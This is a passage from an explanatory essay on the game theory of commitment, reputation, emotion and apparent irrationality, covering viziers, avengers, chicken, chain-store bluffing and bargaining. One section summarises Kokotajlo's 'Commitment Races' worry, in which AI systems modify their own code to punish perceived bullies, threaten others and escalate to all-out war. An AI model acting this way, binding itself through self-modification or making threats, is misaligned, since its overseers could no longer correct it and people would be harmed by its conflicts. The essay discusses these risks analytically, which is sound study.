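It is less clear how much of this happens in real firms. In 1995, Continental Airlines offered its hourly employees $65 for every month it ranked among the top five airlines for punctuality, and the scheme worked surprisingly well for such a small sum. De la Rosa suggests that overconfidence could explain why, but he also reports that Knez and Simester, who studied the case, thought it worked mainly because employees monitored one another.

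An employer who saves money in this way values the employee's mistake, because the saving depends on it. If the project did succeed 80% of the time, as he believes, she would pay him 60 on average under either of his contracts, as much as the accurate man cost. The mistake benefits her only while he is bargaining with her. If she let him choose which projects to start, he might spend her money on bad ones.

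### The dictator and his vizier

A dictator may want a less able minister for a different reason, which is that an able one might overthrow him. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this danger. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits them with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In outline, it works like this:

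1. The dictator appoints a vizier and decides how competent a man to choose.
2. An enemy, who may be strong or weak, plots against the dictator and tries to win the vizier over.
3. The vizier judges how strong the enemy is. The more competent he is, the more often he is right.
4. He stays loyal or joins the plot. A plot with a strong enemy succeeds, while a weak enemy fails and the dictator punishes the vizier.

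Suppose that half of all enemies are strong. A vizier gets 2 if he stays loyal, gets 10 if he joins a strong enemy, and loses 20 if he joins a weak one. If he judges enemies correctly 70% of the time, joining an enemy who seems strong has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so he stays loyal. If he is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is 7 and he betrays the dictator. The dictator then falls whenever the enemy is strong and the vizier notices, which is 45% of the time. The dictator is safe only if the vizier's accuracy is at most about 73%.

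A dictator whose enemies are more dangerous has to settle for an even less competent vizier. If 70% of the enemies are strong, the vizier will stay loyal only if he is right at most about 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to sacrifice competence for loyalty.

The mediocre vizier is perfectly rational. Like the able vizier, he would betray the dictator given a good enough chance of success, but he can't tell when he has one. Bad reasoning could make him more dangerous. If he thought every enemy was strong, he would join every plot, and the dictator would fall half the time. The dictator wants loyalty, and he could also get it by raising the loyal vizier's reward from 2 to 8. Even a vizier who is right 90% of the time would then stay.

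Later models change what the subordinate stands to gain. In Zakharov's (2016) *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines how likely the dictator is to survive. The subordinate also has other work, such as running economic policy. His outside options matter because he has less to fear from a change of regime if the next ruler would employ him. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model in which the subordinate can try to take the dictator's place through a palace or military coup.

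These models show that a dictator could have good reason to appoint mediocre people, but a real dictator might do it out of vanity or to repay a favour. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times article by a co-author of the vizier paper, described the paper's model as a "toy model". It said the model illustrated the events of recent years well, but that such models are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts.

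### Cooperating without looking

Someone who refuses to hear the offer might also be safe, like the mediocre vizier who can't judge it. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak analyse this kind of refusal in *Cooperate without looking* (2015), using a repeated game. In each round, a man receives a sealed envelope containing the amount he could gain by betraying his partner. He decides whether to look inside, and then whether to cooperate. His partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

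Suppose cooperation brings each of them 2 per round. If she continues, there is an 80% chance of another round, so a lasting relationship is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 to him. The envelope contains 4 in 80% of rounds and 30 in the other 20%. If he betrays her, she loses 20.

If he could look without penalty, he would look and cooperate when he found 4, because the relationship is worth more to him than that. When he found 30, he would betray her. A round with him would then be worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2.4 to her on average, so she would rather not deal with him, even though he usually cooperates.

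Now suppose she leaves as soon as he looks or betrays her. If he always cooperates without looking, he gets 10. If he looks, he will lose her anyway, so he may as well take the money, which is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2 on average. He does better by leaving the envelope shut. In general, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ

where *a* is what he gets from each round of cooperation, *w* is the chance of another round, *p* is the chance that the temptation is low, and *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ are the low and high temptations.

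If the high temptation were 40 instead of 30, the average would be 11.2, and he would do better to betray her without opening the envelope. If the high temptation were 9, he would cooperate whatever he found, and she would have no reason to mind his looking. With the other numbers unchanged, his refusal to look makes a difference only when the high temptation is between 10 and 34.

The man in this game is rational, because he gains more by keeping the envelope shut than by opening it. His partner values his reliability. This gives Goetz a better argument about the patriot who might change his mind if he learned one new fact. An intelligence officer who never asks what a foreign government would pay him can't be tempted by the answer, and his own country has reason to prefer him to someone who asks. But he may have good reasons of his own for not asking, so his country needn't look for an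 irrational officer.

A principal benefits when her agent refuses to consider his private gain, but he could do harm if he also ignores information he needs for the work. A hospital may be glad to have a doctor who refuses to hear what a drug company would pay him, but it still needs him to read the company's trial results.

Experimental evidence suggests that people judge others this way. In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016), Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman and colleagues had participants decide whether to help someone at a cost to themselves. Other participants then decided how much money to trust them with. In one experiment, the first group could choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. In the other, the researchers measured how long they took to decide. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see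 how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

Participants who calculated less when others were watching were clearly able to calculate, and may have been adjusting their behaviour to the audience, consciously or not. The observers had something to gain from finding a trustworthy person, and the way a participant helped was useful evidence of trustworthiness.

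### Delegates chosen for their beliefs

The undecided minister described by Ilinov and colleagues is less sure than the president which policy is right, so he investigates, and she gets a better decision. His doubt needn't be a mistake. In the simple example, she gets the right policy whether or not her own 80% confidence was justified. The casino and the employer, by contrast, make their extra money only if the other person's belief turns out to be wrong.

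The president might instead pay the minister to do more research. Ilinov and colleagues largely rule this out, because it would be hard to prove in a dispute how much effort the minister had put into learning or what he had concluded. When they do allow some payments, choosing a minister with the right beliefs works as well as paying a minister according to the policy he picks, and it costs the president nothing. Paying by results can't improve on choosing the right minister, and limiting the policies he may choose from is typically worse. The best minister is the same whether he makes the decision or only recommends one.

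For this to work, the president must know what each candidate thinks before she appoints him. Ilinov and colleagues assume that experts have built public reputations for particular views. Without such a record, a candidate who had already made up his mind could claim to be undecided to get the job, then choose a policy without investigating.

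## The advantage of being a known avenger

An avenger's advantage depends on a challenger who judges him correctly and thinks ahead, whereas the casino makes its money from visitors who misjudge themselves.

In *Rational Rationality*, an essay on game theory, Panchekha claims that "It never hurts to play the rational strategy", but adds in a footnote that there may be good reasons not to be known as a rational agent. Both remarks can be true of the same defender. Once challenged, he does best to yield, but the challenger challenges him only because she knows he will yield.

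Schelling wrote that it is "not a universal advantage" in conflict to be "inalienably and manifestly rational". The word "manifestly" matters because a challenger can't exploit a habit she doesn't know about. "Inalienably" matters too, because a man who could suspend his reasoning whenever it put him at a disadvantage would lose little by being rational the rest of the time.

The avenger's advantage over this man comes about in four steps:

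1. The challenger notices that he is disposed to retaliate.
2. She now expects a fight, so challenging him is worth −5 to her instead of 5.
3. She leaves him alone.
4. He keeps his 10, and never has to pay for the retaliation that she feared.

He pays only when one of the first three steps fails, so the value of his disposition depends on how often that happens.

### How much deterrence it takes

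Let *P* be what peace is worth to the defender, *Y* what he gets by yielding and *F* what he gets by fighting, with *P* above *Y* and *Y* above *F*. Suppose that challengers always challenge a man who would yield, so a rational defender gets *Y*. An avenger gets *P* if his disposition prevents the challenge and *F* if it doesn't. If *d* is the probability that it does, he can expect *dP* + (1 − *d*)*F*, which is more than *Y* when

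*d* > (*Y* − *F*)/(*P* − *F*)

In the running example, *P* is 10, *Y* is 4 and *F* is 1, so the disposition is an advantage if it prevents more than 3/9, or one third, of challenges. An avenger who deters half his challengers averages 5.5, compared with the rational defender's 4, but one who deters only a quarter averages 3.25.

The worse a fight would be for the defender, the more reliably his disposition to fight must deter challenges to be worth having. If his payoff from fighting were −50 instead of 1, it would have to prevent more than 90% of them. A temper that helps someone in disputes over a parking space could therefore be a terrible quality in someone who controls nuclear weapons.

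In real life, some people would leave even a pushover alone, so an avenger's reputation gains him nothing with them. Suppose only half of the people a defender meets would challenge him if they expected him to yield. The rational defender then averages 7. An avenger does better if fewer than a third of the people he meets challenge him, so he has to deter more than a third of the challenges he would otherwise face.

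Other challengers will go ahead whatever they expect, some because they can't understand a threat and some because they would enjoy the fight. Schelling also warned that an enemy with no tolerable alternative may react "like a trapped lion". If a fraction *k* of challengers can't be deterred and the avenger deters all the rest, he can expect 10(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 10 − 9*k*. This is more than the 4 that a man who yields gets only if *k* is below two thirds. The avenger averages 7.3 when three in ten challengers can't be deterred, and 3.7 when seven in ten can't.

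Even a sensible challenger won't hold back if she takes the avenger for an ordinary man. Suppose challengers recognise his disposition with probability *s*. It then prevents a challenge with probability *s*(1 − *k*), which must exceed one third for him to benefit. If three in ten challengers can't be deterred, he averages 4.78 when the others recognise him 60% of the time, but 3.52 when they recognise him 40% of the time.

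Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, illustrates the extreme case with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine, which will destroy all human and animal life if anyone attacks the country. Nobody can switch it off, so the threat would be credible if the Americans knew about it. But the Soviet premier is saving the announcement for Monday, and a deranged American officer sends a bomber before then. With *s* at zero, the Soviets suffer the harms of the disposition without getting any of its benefits.

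If the defender acts for a principal and these payoffs are the principal's, she has reason to prefer an avenger to a rational delegate whenever the condition holds, even if her delegate's goals are the same as hers. She prefers the avenger because of how other people react to him. The argument for rational delegates depended on the assumption that there were no such reactions.

### Emotions as guarantors

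A calm man can't easily turn himself into an avenger. Even if he resolves to retaliate whatever the consequences, he will still have equally good reasons to yield when someone challenges him. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, found a similar problem for extortion. A threatener can't get any money from her victim if she can't commit herself to carrying out the threat and doing so would leave her worse off.

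People often take threats more seriously than standard analyses predict. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes that communicated threats work through beliefs and emotions, sometimes with dramatic effects where those analyses predict none.

In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), the economist Jack Hirshleifer made emotion central to the problem. An angry man doesn't need to leave a deposit with a third party to make his threat believable, because his anger will make him carry it out. In *The Affections and the Passions* (1993), Hirshleifer distinguished affections, which are stable goodwill or ill will towards particular people, from passions, which are responses to friendly or unfriendly acts.

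A passion deters people only if they can avoid provoking it. A man who hates his neighbour and will hurt her wherever she parks gives her no reason to keep off his drive. If he loses his temper only when she parks there, she has a reason to park elsewhere. Schelling argued similarly that a nuclear threat of massive destruction may work only if it includes an implicit promise to spare an enemy who complies.

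Goodwill can fail as well. Hirshleifer's example is King Lear, who gives his kingdom to two of his daughters, and they treat him badly anyway. Hirshleifer also required any theory of this kind to show that emotions bring people material gains, not just the pleasure of revenge, because emotional people couldn't otherwise survive in competition with rational, self-interested ones.

The economist Robert Frank developed a broader theory in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), treating emotions as commitment devices (Collins, 2012, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*). Guilt restrains a person who could profit by cheating, and anger makes a person punish a cheat even when a dispassionate calculation would tell him to let it go. Frank argued that natural selection shaped these emotions to do this, so nobody has to calculate that anger will be useful. In Pinker's account of the moral emotions, people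 have these feelings because such feelings helped their ancestors, and the feelings can be sincere.

*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment on one part of this theory. A participant proposed how to split a dollar with another player, who could accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Before the offer, the other player sent a written demand and a short video of her face. She was really an actress who showed either anger or a neutral expression.

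When the woman in the video demanded 70%, participants offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference. Reed and DeScioli think this is because people often reject less than half anyway, so the demand for 50% was already believable. The experiment supports the claim that anger makes a doubtful threat more credible. It doesn't show that angry people carry out their threats, since the woman was following a script.

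Friedman and Singh (2006), in *Equilibrium Vengeance*, built a model to see whether vengeful people could pass Hirshleifer's test. One player decides whether to trust another. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and he cooperates, both get 1. If he betrays her, he gets 2 and she gets −1, but she can then lower her own payoff further to hurt him. If she cares only about her own payoff, she would never do that, so he would betray her. She therefore doesn't trust him, and both get 0 instead of 1.

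Suppose she gives up 0.5 for each unit of harm she does him. If she is angry enough to give up 0.6 for revenge, she will do him 1.2 of harm and leave him with 0.8. He would rather cooperate and get 1, so she can safely trust him. If she would give up only 0.4, he would still have 1.2 after his punishment, so her milder anger would not stop him from betraying her.

Anger well beyond the necessary level is wasteful too. It brings no extra cooperation, and she loses more when she punishes a man who meant to cooperate but overslept or got stuck in traffic. When there is a small amount of such error and some uncertainty about how vengeful a person is, that person does best with either no vengefulness or somewhat more than the minimum that works.

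According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, Frank thinks calculating, selfish people would chronically do much worse than most of us. Friedman and Singh's results are less favourable to emotion. Their model has two long-run equilibria. In one, only unvengeful people survive and nobody gains from trust. In the other, vengeful and unvengeful people survive together and both benefit.

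*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that the game theory behind Frank's version has to rely on "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that rational people can hold themselves to cooperation even when they would gain more by cheating. According to the paper, this idea has met devastating criticism. The objection has less force against Friedman and Singh, who assume that betrayal changes what the victim wants. She gets enough satisfaction from revenge to outweigh what she loses by taking it, like the malicious plaintiff who would pay to go to trial. She is rational by the strict definition, so the model is a defence of having a taste for revenge.

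### Avengers, threat-ignorers and promise-keepers

A threat-ignorer protects himself without hurting anyone. Suppose a gangster can threaten to burn down a shop unless the owner pays her, and she is committed to carrying out any threat she makes. The owner gets 10 if she makes no threat, 6 if he pays and 0 if the shop burns. The gangster gets 0, 4 and −1 in the same three cases. She will threaten an owner who would pay, but not one who she knows would refuse.

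The deterrence condition also applies to him, so with *Y* at 6 and *F* at 0, his disposition has to prevent more than 60% of threats. His disposition makes a difference only when the gangster would really burn the shop, because a rational owner would also refuse if he knew her threat was empty.

People can get the same protection by making themselves unable to comply. Schelling mentions an old English law that made it a serious crime to buy off coastal pirates. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who don't dare pay, though the law looks cruel to the victims. The secret ballot works similarly, because a voter can't prove to a bully that he obeyed. Pinker's example is the sticker on a delivery truck that reads "Driver does not know combination to safe".

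A promise-keeper is disposed to keep its word even when it would benefit from breaking it. In *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), the evolutionary theorist Matthijs van Veelen explains the benefit with a trust game. An investor can hand money to a second player, the money doubles, and the second player decides how much to send back. Suppose the investor has 10 and the second player promises to return 13 of the resulting 20. A rational player who will never meet the investor again would keep all 20, so the investor, expecting this, keeps her 10 and he gets nothing. If she knows that he keeps his promises, she invests and ends up with 13, and he ends up with 7.

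The same disposition could save a life. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* discusses Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears she will go to the police. She promises not to, but he doesn't believe her because she would lose nothing by breaking her word. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that each could expose the other. *Virtue is a grace* objects that few victims have anything bad enough to confess. If the kidnapper knew that she kept every promise, he could release her without fearing prison.

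| Disposition | If the other party recognises it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Avenger | He gets 10 instead of 4; the challenger gets 0 instead of 5 | He gets 1; the challenger gets −5 |
| Threat-ignorer | He gets 10 instead of 6; the gangster gets 0 instead of 4 | He gets 0; the gangster gets −1 |
| Promise-keeper | He gets 7 instead of 0; the investor gets 13 instead of 10 | He gets 0; the investor keeps 10 |

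The challenger and the gangster would both rather deal with someone rational, while the investor is glad to find a promise-keeper. But people can also benefit from dealing with an avenger. In Friedman and Singh's model, the man gets a payoff of 1 because his fear of the woman's revenge lets her trust him. If she were known to be forgiving, she would refuse to deal with him and he would get 0.

The avenger and the promise-keeper also take their losses at different times. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out that nobody has to carry out a successful threat, whereas the promiser has to keep a successful promise. So the avenger loses when he fails to deter someone, while the promise-keeper loses whenever someone trusts him, because he gives up 13 that he could have kept.

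That sacrifice is wasted on people who would have trusted anyone. If a fraction *t* of investors hand their money to every stranger and the rest can recognise a promise-keeper, a rational cheat averages 20*t* and a promise-keeper gets 7. Keeping promises earns more than cheating only if *t* is below 35%. Like an avenger, a promise-keeper benefits only when the people he deals with react to his disposition.

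### Punishing the wrong person

An avenger also has to know whom to punish. One reader of *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* pointed out that a government can easily tell where a land-based missile came from, but would find it much harder to verify that strange symptoms in one part of the country were caused by a particular adversary's biological weapon. It might then retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

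Such mistakes draw the avenger into pointless fights. They also weaken his threat, because a challenger has less reason to leave him alone if he may punish her anyway. Suppose that she escapes detection with probability *h* if she moves against him, and that he wrongly retaliates with probability *m* if she doesn't. Challenging him is worth 5*h* − 5(1 − *h*), or 10*h* − 5, while leaving him alone is worth −5*m*. If he never punishes the innocent, she will challenge him only when her chance of escaping is above 50%, but that threshold falls to 40% if he wrongly punishes her a fifth of the time.

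### When both sides are committed

An avenger also relies on the other side still being free to back down. Game theorists study what happens when neither side can in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each has to decide whether to swerve. Suppose that:

- if both swerve, they get 2 each;
- if one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 4 and the second gets 0;
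- if both go straight, they crash and get −6 each.

The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises, and in each of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. A driver can secure the equilibrium she prefers by throwing her steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, since his best choice is then to swerve. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, says that a commitment has to be observable and irreversible to be effective. Irreversibility also makes it dangerous, because if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve in response to what the other has done.

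A committed driver's average payoff depends on how many other drivers are committed. Let *c* be the fraction of drivers who have thrown away their steering wheels. Suppose that when two drivers who can still steer meet, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, so each averages 2. A driver who can still steer swerves for a committed one. Committed drivers therefore average 4(1 − *c*) − 6*c*, and drivers who can still steer average 2(1 − *c*).

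| Share of drivers committed | Committed drivers average | Others average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0 | 1.2 |

Being committed is an advantage only while fewer than a quarter of drivers are committed. If drivers keep throwing away their steering wheels until doing so no longer gives an advantage, everyone ends up with 1.5, less than the 2 they would all have had if nobody had started.

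Two avengers can be neighbours for years without fighting if each respects what the other regards as his. But they may disagree about what counts as a wrong. If both believe that a parking space is theirs, each will see the other's parking there as a provocation and his own retaliation as justified. A threat-ignorer faces a similar danger from a gangster who has committed herself to burning shops. In the earlier example, he gets 0 and she gets −1, although both would have preferred almost any bargain.

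One side's commitment can also provoke the other to make its own. Pinker describes protesters who lie down on a railway line to stop a train. Because the engineer can still stop, he has to. The railway company responds by telling him to set the throttle so that the train moves anyway. Pinker calls this a "cycle of self-incapacitation", in which each side tries to gain by having less control than the other.

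In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that advanced AI systems could get into a contest of this kind. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past misbehaviour created the situation they are in. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two such agents meet, the one that has already committed itself can largely control what the other does.

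An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time. It gives way to any commitments it has learned about before making its own, so it has an incentive to commit before it learns much about the other side. The agents would do better as a group if they studied the world and each other before committing, but each can gain by committing early.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks bullying means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, a rule that picks the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could hope for. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

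The two rules can give quite different divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of the most they could use, about $67 for A and $33 for B. If A is committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about $117 in total, and each regards the other's demand as bullying.

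An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that pressure to act early could make them commit before they are wise enough to see the problem. Another objection is that people today fairly rarely get into costly fights or submit to threats. He answers that an AI system could alter its own code to bind itself far more easily than a person can, and that people do make brutal threats where no authority restrains them. He isn't certain that the problem is big, and his example shows how a disaster could happen without establishing how likely it is.

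It might help if agents could make their commitments conditional. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of an AI system that cooperates if and only if the other party has committed to the same strategy. Such a system can cooperate without leaving itself open to exploitation. But the agenda also warns that credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

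*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argued that an agent could easily resist the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within a week, an update reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining proposal is meant to keep a small overlap between agents' commitments from turning into a disaster.

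Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have carried out the threat for long, and he asks readers to imagine how badly things would have gone if she could have.

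## Appearing irrational: reputation, bluff and the evidence

A toddler who threatens to hold her breath may get the candy even though she would soon give up, as long as her parents aren't sure she would. Perhaps a rational adult can also get an avenger's protection by letting other people suspect he is irrational. Many of Goetz's readers believed something close to this when they defended revenge in repeated dealings. If they were right, a defender who faces a long line of challengers only has to behave like an avenger while later challengers are watching, and he can do that without an avenger's disposition.

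### Why repetition isn't enough

Suppose the defender will meet ten challengers, one after another, and each sees what happened to those before him. As before, the defender gets 10 from a challenger who leaves him alone, 4 if he yields and 1 if he retaliates. Retaliating against the first challenger leaves him 3 worse off than yielding, but he gains 6 from every later challenger he frightens off, so retaliating seems worthwhile.

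In 1978, Reinhard Selten showed that retaliating to deter later challengers fails if everybody knows that the defender is rational and how many challengers there are. Suppose there are ten. The defender will yield to the tenth because there are no later challengers to deter. The ninth can work out that the tenth will challenge him whatever happens, so retaliating against the ninth can't benefit him later and he will yield to her too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. Selten's example was a chain store with a possible rival in each town, and economists call his result the chain-store paradox. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out that, by this logic, even if the store has fought every rival so far, the next one still expects it to share the market.

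The paradox depends on a last encounter. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the supply of challengers never runs out, there is an equilibrium in which the threat to fight is credible. But there are many other equilibria, so an endless series of encounters doesn't guarantee the defender protection.

### A small doubt

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by having the rivals think there is a small chance that the firm enjoys fighting, like the malicious plaintiff who would pay to go to trial. Milgrom and Roberts published a similar solution in the same journal issue, but in their model the firm definitely loses by fighting, and the rivals can't rule out that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. A firm that follows such a rule is closer to an avenger. The rational firm behaves much the same in both models.

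In the running game, let *p* be the probability challengers assign to the defender being a true avenger. A challenger gets 5 if the defender yields and −5 if he retaliates, so she leaves him alone if she thinks he is more likely than not to retaliate. A rational defender always yields to the last challenger, so *p* has to be above one half to deter her.

Now suppose that two challengers remain and *p* is 0.3. If a rational defender yields to the first, the second will know that he is rational and challenge him as well, so he gets 4 + 4 = 8. If he retaliates, he gets 1 now, and the rest depends on what the last challenger concludes:

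- If she thinks only avengers retaliate, she leaves him alone. He gets 1 + 10 = 11, so every rational defender would want to retaliate.
- If every rational defender retaliates, she learns nothing from it. Her estimate stays at 0.3 and she challenges him, so he gets 1 + 4 = 5 and would have done better to yield.

In equilibrium, a rational defender therefore retaliates with probability 3/7. At that rate, the last challenger, having seen him retaliate, thinks he is equally likely to be an avenger or a bluffer. She leaves him alone half the time, which makes retaliating worth 1 + 7 = 8 to him, the same as yielding.

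Overall, the first of these two challengers faces a 0.3 chance of meeting an avenger and a 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 chance of meeting a rational man who will retaliate anyway. The total is 0.6, so she stays away. The bluffing has doubled the chance of retaliation, and so *p* only had to be above one quarter to deter her. With three challengers left, a rational defender has more to protect and bluffs more readily, so the threshold halves again. With *n* encounters left, a challenger stays away if

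*p* > (1/2)ⁿ

| Encounters left | Chance of a true avenger needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | about 3% |
| 10 | about 0.1% |

In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals stay out when more than ten encounters remain, even if they think there is only one chance in a thousand that the firm likes fighting. They stay out because they are sure that a rational firm would fight to protect its reputation.

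The one half in the formula comes from the challenger's payoffs. If a successful challenge gained her 9 and a failed one lost her only 1, she would stay away only if the chance of retaliation were above 90%. The formula would then be *p* > 0.9ⁿ, and with ten encounters left, the chance that the defender was an avenger would have to be about 35% to deter her. A small doubt about the defender is therefore much less likely to deter challengers who have little to lose.

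### How the bluff ends

Suppose the defender is rational and faces twenty challengers, who initially think there is a 10% chance that he is an avenger. The first 17 leave him alone. When three are left, the chance of retaliation, counting both the possibility that he is an avenger and the possibility that he is rational, has fallen to 40%, so the next one challenges him. Being rational, he retaliates one time in three. If he yields, the last two know he is rational and challenge him too. If he retaliates, they raise their estimate that he is an avenger to 25%, and the next challenger is indifferent between challenging him and leaving him alone.

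The bluff fails because a reputation is worth defending only while enough encounters remain for the bluffer to benefit from it. The challengers also know how many remain, so they start testing him when they expect him to stop defending it.

We can compare him with a true avenger using the numbers below, which are average totals over the twenty encounters, with the same payoffs for everyone.

| Defender | Total payoff |
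|---|---|
| Avenger whom everyone recognises | 200 |
| Rational, with a 10% chance of being an avenger in challengers' eyes | 182 |
| Avenger, with the same 10% chance in challengers' eyes | about 180 |
| Rational, and everyone knows it | 80 |

The unrecognised avenger does slightly worse than the bluffer who imitates him, because he keeps retaliating when there is nobody left to impress. A principal would want the true avenger only if other people could recognise him, and even then he would earn her only 18 more than the bluffer over twenty encounters. In a single encounter, a recognised avenger gets 10 and the bluffer gets 4. So the objection from repeated dealings largely holds for long relationships but barely applies to short ones.

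The bluffer still depends on true avengers, or at least on people's belief in them. If challengers were certain that no avengers existed, he would get 80. But Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the bluff can work even if every challenger knows that the bluffer is rational, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. He may then retaliate to impress the others, so each challenger has reason to stay away.

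The model also works only if the defender is patient. In the running game, retaliating lowers his payoff by 3 now and can raise it by 6 in each later encounter. If he values each encounter at less than a third of the one before, even an endless series of gains doesn't make up for the initial loss. The reputation is also fragile, since yielding once proves that he isn't an avenger. Kreps and Wilson admit that they "loaded the deck" in this respect, but think fragility is part of what makes a reputation powerful. A defender whose reputation could survive an occasional surrender would have less reason to fight for it.

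Their more serious worry was that a theorist could get almost any result he wanted by choosing what the players are initially unsure of, and game theory provides no basis for choosing among these doubts. For example, if challengers wondered whether the defender always kept his promises, he might have reason to imitate a promise-keeper. The models explain how a small suspicion of vengefulness grows into effective deterrence, but whether people have that suspicion is an empirical question.

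Evidence of bluffing is hard to find, because a successful bluff leaves little to observe. As the doubt in Milgrom and Roberts's model shrinks towards zero, firms almost never fight, yet the threat still keeps some rivals out. Governments found many cases of shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors in the early twentieth century, but Milgrom and Roberts concede that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter other competitors.

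### Bargaining with someone who may be obstinate

The defender was the only player with a reputation to protect, but in bargaining both sides often have one. When Kreps and Wilson let the same two players meet repeatedly, each unsure whether the other would ever back down, the game became a version of chicken. Abreu and Gul (2000) developed this idea into a theory of bargaining in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Each bargainer may be rational or obstinate. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share, accepts any offer of at least that share and rejects everything else.

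Suppose two people are dividing $100 and an obstinate bargainer on either side would demand $60. A rational bargainer also demands $60, because revealing that he is rational would leave him with the $40 the other side offers. Each then waits for the other to give in, and each month of delay costs them 10% of what they would receive. A rational bargainer has to give in at a rate that leaves his opponent just willing to wait. Waiting costs her 10% of the $40 she could take now, or $4 a month, and she gains $20 if he gives in. So he gives in at a rate of 4/20, or 20% a month.

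The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely it seems that he is obstinate. If each begins with a 10% chance of being obstinate, then after about 11.5 months each is certain that the other is, and no rational bargainer holds out longer than that. When both bluff, a rational bargainer can expect a payoff worth $40 today, which he could have had by giving in at the start, so neither gains anything by bluffing.

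The result changes if one of them is more likely to be obstinate. Suppose the chance is still 10% for her but only 1% for him. He would then have to hold out for about 23 months to convince her that he is obstinate, while she would need only 11.5 months to convince him. In the equilibrium, he gives in immediately with probability 90%. Even if she is rational, she benefits from her reputation, because she can expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = $58 while he can expect $40.

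Abreu and Gul find that a bargainer is stronger if he is more likely to be obstinate, if his opponent is less patient, or if he demands less. When both sides are very unlikely to be obstinate and obstinacy could take many forms, the delays disappear and patience determines the shares, so a bargainer half as impatient as his opponent gets twice as much.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the theory in a laboratory by introducing obstinate types into the game. Participants imitated these types, as the theory predicts, so people seem to understand the bluff. But they also made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflicts longer than the theory predicts, so they may overuse it.

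### Anger, real and acted

Anger is one of the easier forms of apparent irrationality to study, because a researcher can have one negotiator display it and measure what the other concedes. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus cites psychological studies by Sinaceur, Tiedens, Van Kleef and others as showing that anger and emotional volatility can help a negotiator win concessions. She also cites evidence from Seanon Wong that anger influenced bargaining in the Berlin Crisis when usually stoic leaders showed it. This fits the idea that anger has to respond to something. The other side can infer from a calm man's outburst that it has touched on something he cares about, but it learns little from the anger of a man who is always shouting.

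The anger doesn't have to be real, since an actress's display was enough to raise offers in Reed and DeScioli's experiment. But the participants saw only a short video of her. Over a long negotiation, the other side has more chances to notice that someone is faking anger, and if they do, they have reason to think he had no better way of making his threat believable.

Even a convincing display of irrationality might harm the person who puts it on, since the other party may concede today and avoid him afterwards. That matters little to a tourist haggling over a carpet, but a government has to keep dealing with the states it threatens.

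### Madness as a strategy

Machiavelli wrote that it can be wise to simulate madness. The modern version of this advice comes from nuclear strategy, where carrying out a threat could destroy the country that made it. On 26 March 1959, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness" at the Boston Public Library. McManus describes the lecture as the first and most complete statement of what people now call the madman theory.

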